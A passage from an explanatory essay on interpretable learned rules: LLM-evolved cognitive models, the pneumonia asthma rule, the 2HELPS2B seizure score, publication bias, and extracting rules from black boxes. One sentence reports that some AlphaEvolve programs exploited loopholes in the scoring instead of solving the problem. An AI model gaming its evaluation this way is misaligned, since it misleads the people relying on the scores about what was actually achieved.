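However, in an earlier report on the tool, Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that a simple neural network predicted the choices significantly better than the programs, so it must have captured something about the behaviour that they missed. Some of the programs were also hard to follow.

*DisCo*, a system from November 2026, addresses the second problem. According to *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, it selects programs for interpretability as well as accuracy and regularly removes parameters that a program doesn't need.

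A short program that predicts behaviour accurately may still misdescribe the mental process behind it. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to describe how people and language models play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and acknowledges that the programs may not correspond to the real causes of the behaviour. A program that copies the opponent's last move and one that tracks the opponent's favourite move could make nearly the same predictions against an opponent who rarely changes. To tell which is right, a psychologist would have to design an opponent against whom the two programs predict different choices. Reading the programs makes it possible to design that test, whereas an equally accurate neural network would help much less.

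### An asthma rule and a seizure score

The best-known medical case is one in which doctors read a rule and decided not to trust it. In the 1990s, American researchers compared several models for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned rules directly from past records, and they included this one:

IF the patient has asthma THEN the risk of death is lower

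A rule learned from patient data predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Clinicians knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain the result: hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment reduced their risk. The rule was accurate for patients who received this care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment they needed.

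The most accurate model in the comparison was a neural network. It had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see. The researchers judged it too risky to use on patients and preferred logistic regression. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, later found the asthma pattern again with a newer kind of readable model, in which the risk for each input is shown as a graph that an expert can edit.

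The rule clearly led to a decision that the researchers might not otherwise have made. It was learned from the same data as the network rather than extracted from the network, and it gave them reason to worry about what the network might have learned. Testing accuracy on past records would not have revealed the problem, because the rule was right about those records. Nobody knows how many deaths the decision prevented, because no hospital tried the alternative.

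A learned model can also go straight to the bedside. Doctors monitor the brain activity of seriously ill patients with an EEG, because many seizures cause no visible movement. The monitoring is expensive, and they have to decide how long to continue. The 2HELPS2B score helps them by adding up points, and its name is a reminder of the items:

| Sign | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating EEG pattern faster than **2 H**z | 1 |
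| Isolated **e**pileptiform discharges, such as spikes | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns, such as **l**ateralised periodic discharges | 1 |
| Extra fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern ("**p**lus" features) | 1 |
| An earlier **s**eizure | 1 |
| **B**rief rhythmic discharges | **2** |

An algorithm chose the signs and the whole-number points from the records of several thousand patients. The score converts to a risk of seizure by a simple formula:

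risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

A patient with no points has a risk of about 5%, so doctors can consider stopping early. Three points mean a risk of 50%, and five mean 88%. A neurologist can add up the points without a computer and see which sign accounts for each one. If she thinks an apparent spike came from a loose electrode, she can subtract that point.

Later research tested the score on new patients, and its developers reported that hospitals using it monitored patients for less time and so could monitor more of them. Shorter monitoring is much closer to a useful outcome than a high rating from a panel of doctors, but it is good only if doctors don't miss more seizures. A doctor could also save the same amount of time by following the table mechanically, without gaining any insight from it. The table's readability matters most when an input is wrong and when persuading doctors to use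 it.

### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Successes like these attract attention, but a company that tries a learned rule and drops it has little reason to write a paper. A few good reports can therefore come from rules that don't work at all. Suppose 50 factories adopt a useless maintenance rule. Each expects about 100 faults a year, but the number varies by chance. On ordinary assumptions about random events, about four of the 50 will see at least 20 fewer faults in the year after adopting the rule than in the year before. If only those four publish, readers will see four apparent successes and no failures. Factories are also more likely to try something new after a bad year, when the next year would probably have been better anyway.

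A comparison group solves much of this problem. If half of the factories waited a year before adopting the rule, those using the useless rule would do no better than those that waited. Among the cases above, mathematics needs a comparison group least, because whether a cap set is a record doesn't depend on what else happened. Google could at least compare its new scheduling rule with the old one on the same simulated jobs, whereas the asthma case has no comparison.

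Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reading a model. FunSearch's symmetric search did better than its unrestricted one, but no second team worked on the problem without seeing the code. Such a team might have guessed the symmetry from the set itself or from earlier work on the problem.

Georgiev and colleagues report on every problem they tried, including those where AlphaEvolve didn't match known results, and they describe programs that exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Google DeepMind's 2026 list contains only successes. The seven-day demonstration of EvoMaestro is a single case too, and the expert in it was the co-author who had advised on the design. Liang and colleagues say they use it only as an illustration for this reason.

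Useful applications may also go unreported. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful in practice, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of success are a small fraction of the literature. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often learned rules help, and could either overstate or understate it.

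### Rules extracted from a black box

None of the programs and rules above explains a trained black-box model. The seizure score and the asthma rule came directly from patient records. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a language model to write code, but the code describes how to build cap sets or schedule jobs, not how the language model works.

Zhan and colleagues' method is the closest to extraction. It starts with a neural network in place of the program and replaces the network with code one step at a time. At each step, it picks the code whose outputs best match those of the current version, much as a querying method fits rules to a network's predictions. But it also retrains the program on the mouse data between steps, so the finished program may disagree with the network it replaced.

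Rules can also work alongside a black box. Orgad and colleagues describe a system by Prenosil and colleagues (2025) that combines GPT-4 with a rule-based expert system to extract data from clinical records, and they say its transparency gave radiologists the confidence to use it while keeping oversight. Here too, the rules are a separate part of the system and don't explain how GPT-4 processes a record.

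Computer security seems a promising field for extracted rules because analysts already write, edit and share rules that detect malicious files. If a network learned to recognise a new family of malware, an analyst could extract a draft rule from it, remove any condition that looked accidental, and test the rest on an archive of harmless files. A scanner could then run the rule without the network. However, it is hard to find a public, well-documented case, in security or elsewhere, of a team extracting rules from a trained black box, using them routinely and measuring what changed.

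Secrecy may be part of the reason, since attackers who read a published detection rule learn what to avoid. But organisations also have alternatives to extracting rules. One that needs only predictions can run the network, and one that wants readable rules can often learn them directly from its records, as the developers of the seizure score did. Extraction is more useful when the records are confidential or lost, when the network's predictions are easier to learn from than noisy records, or when somebody has to inspect a network that is already in use. The factory's engineer still has her 1,000 cases, so it makes sense for her to start with those unless she needs to know what the network itself is doing.
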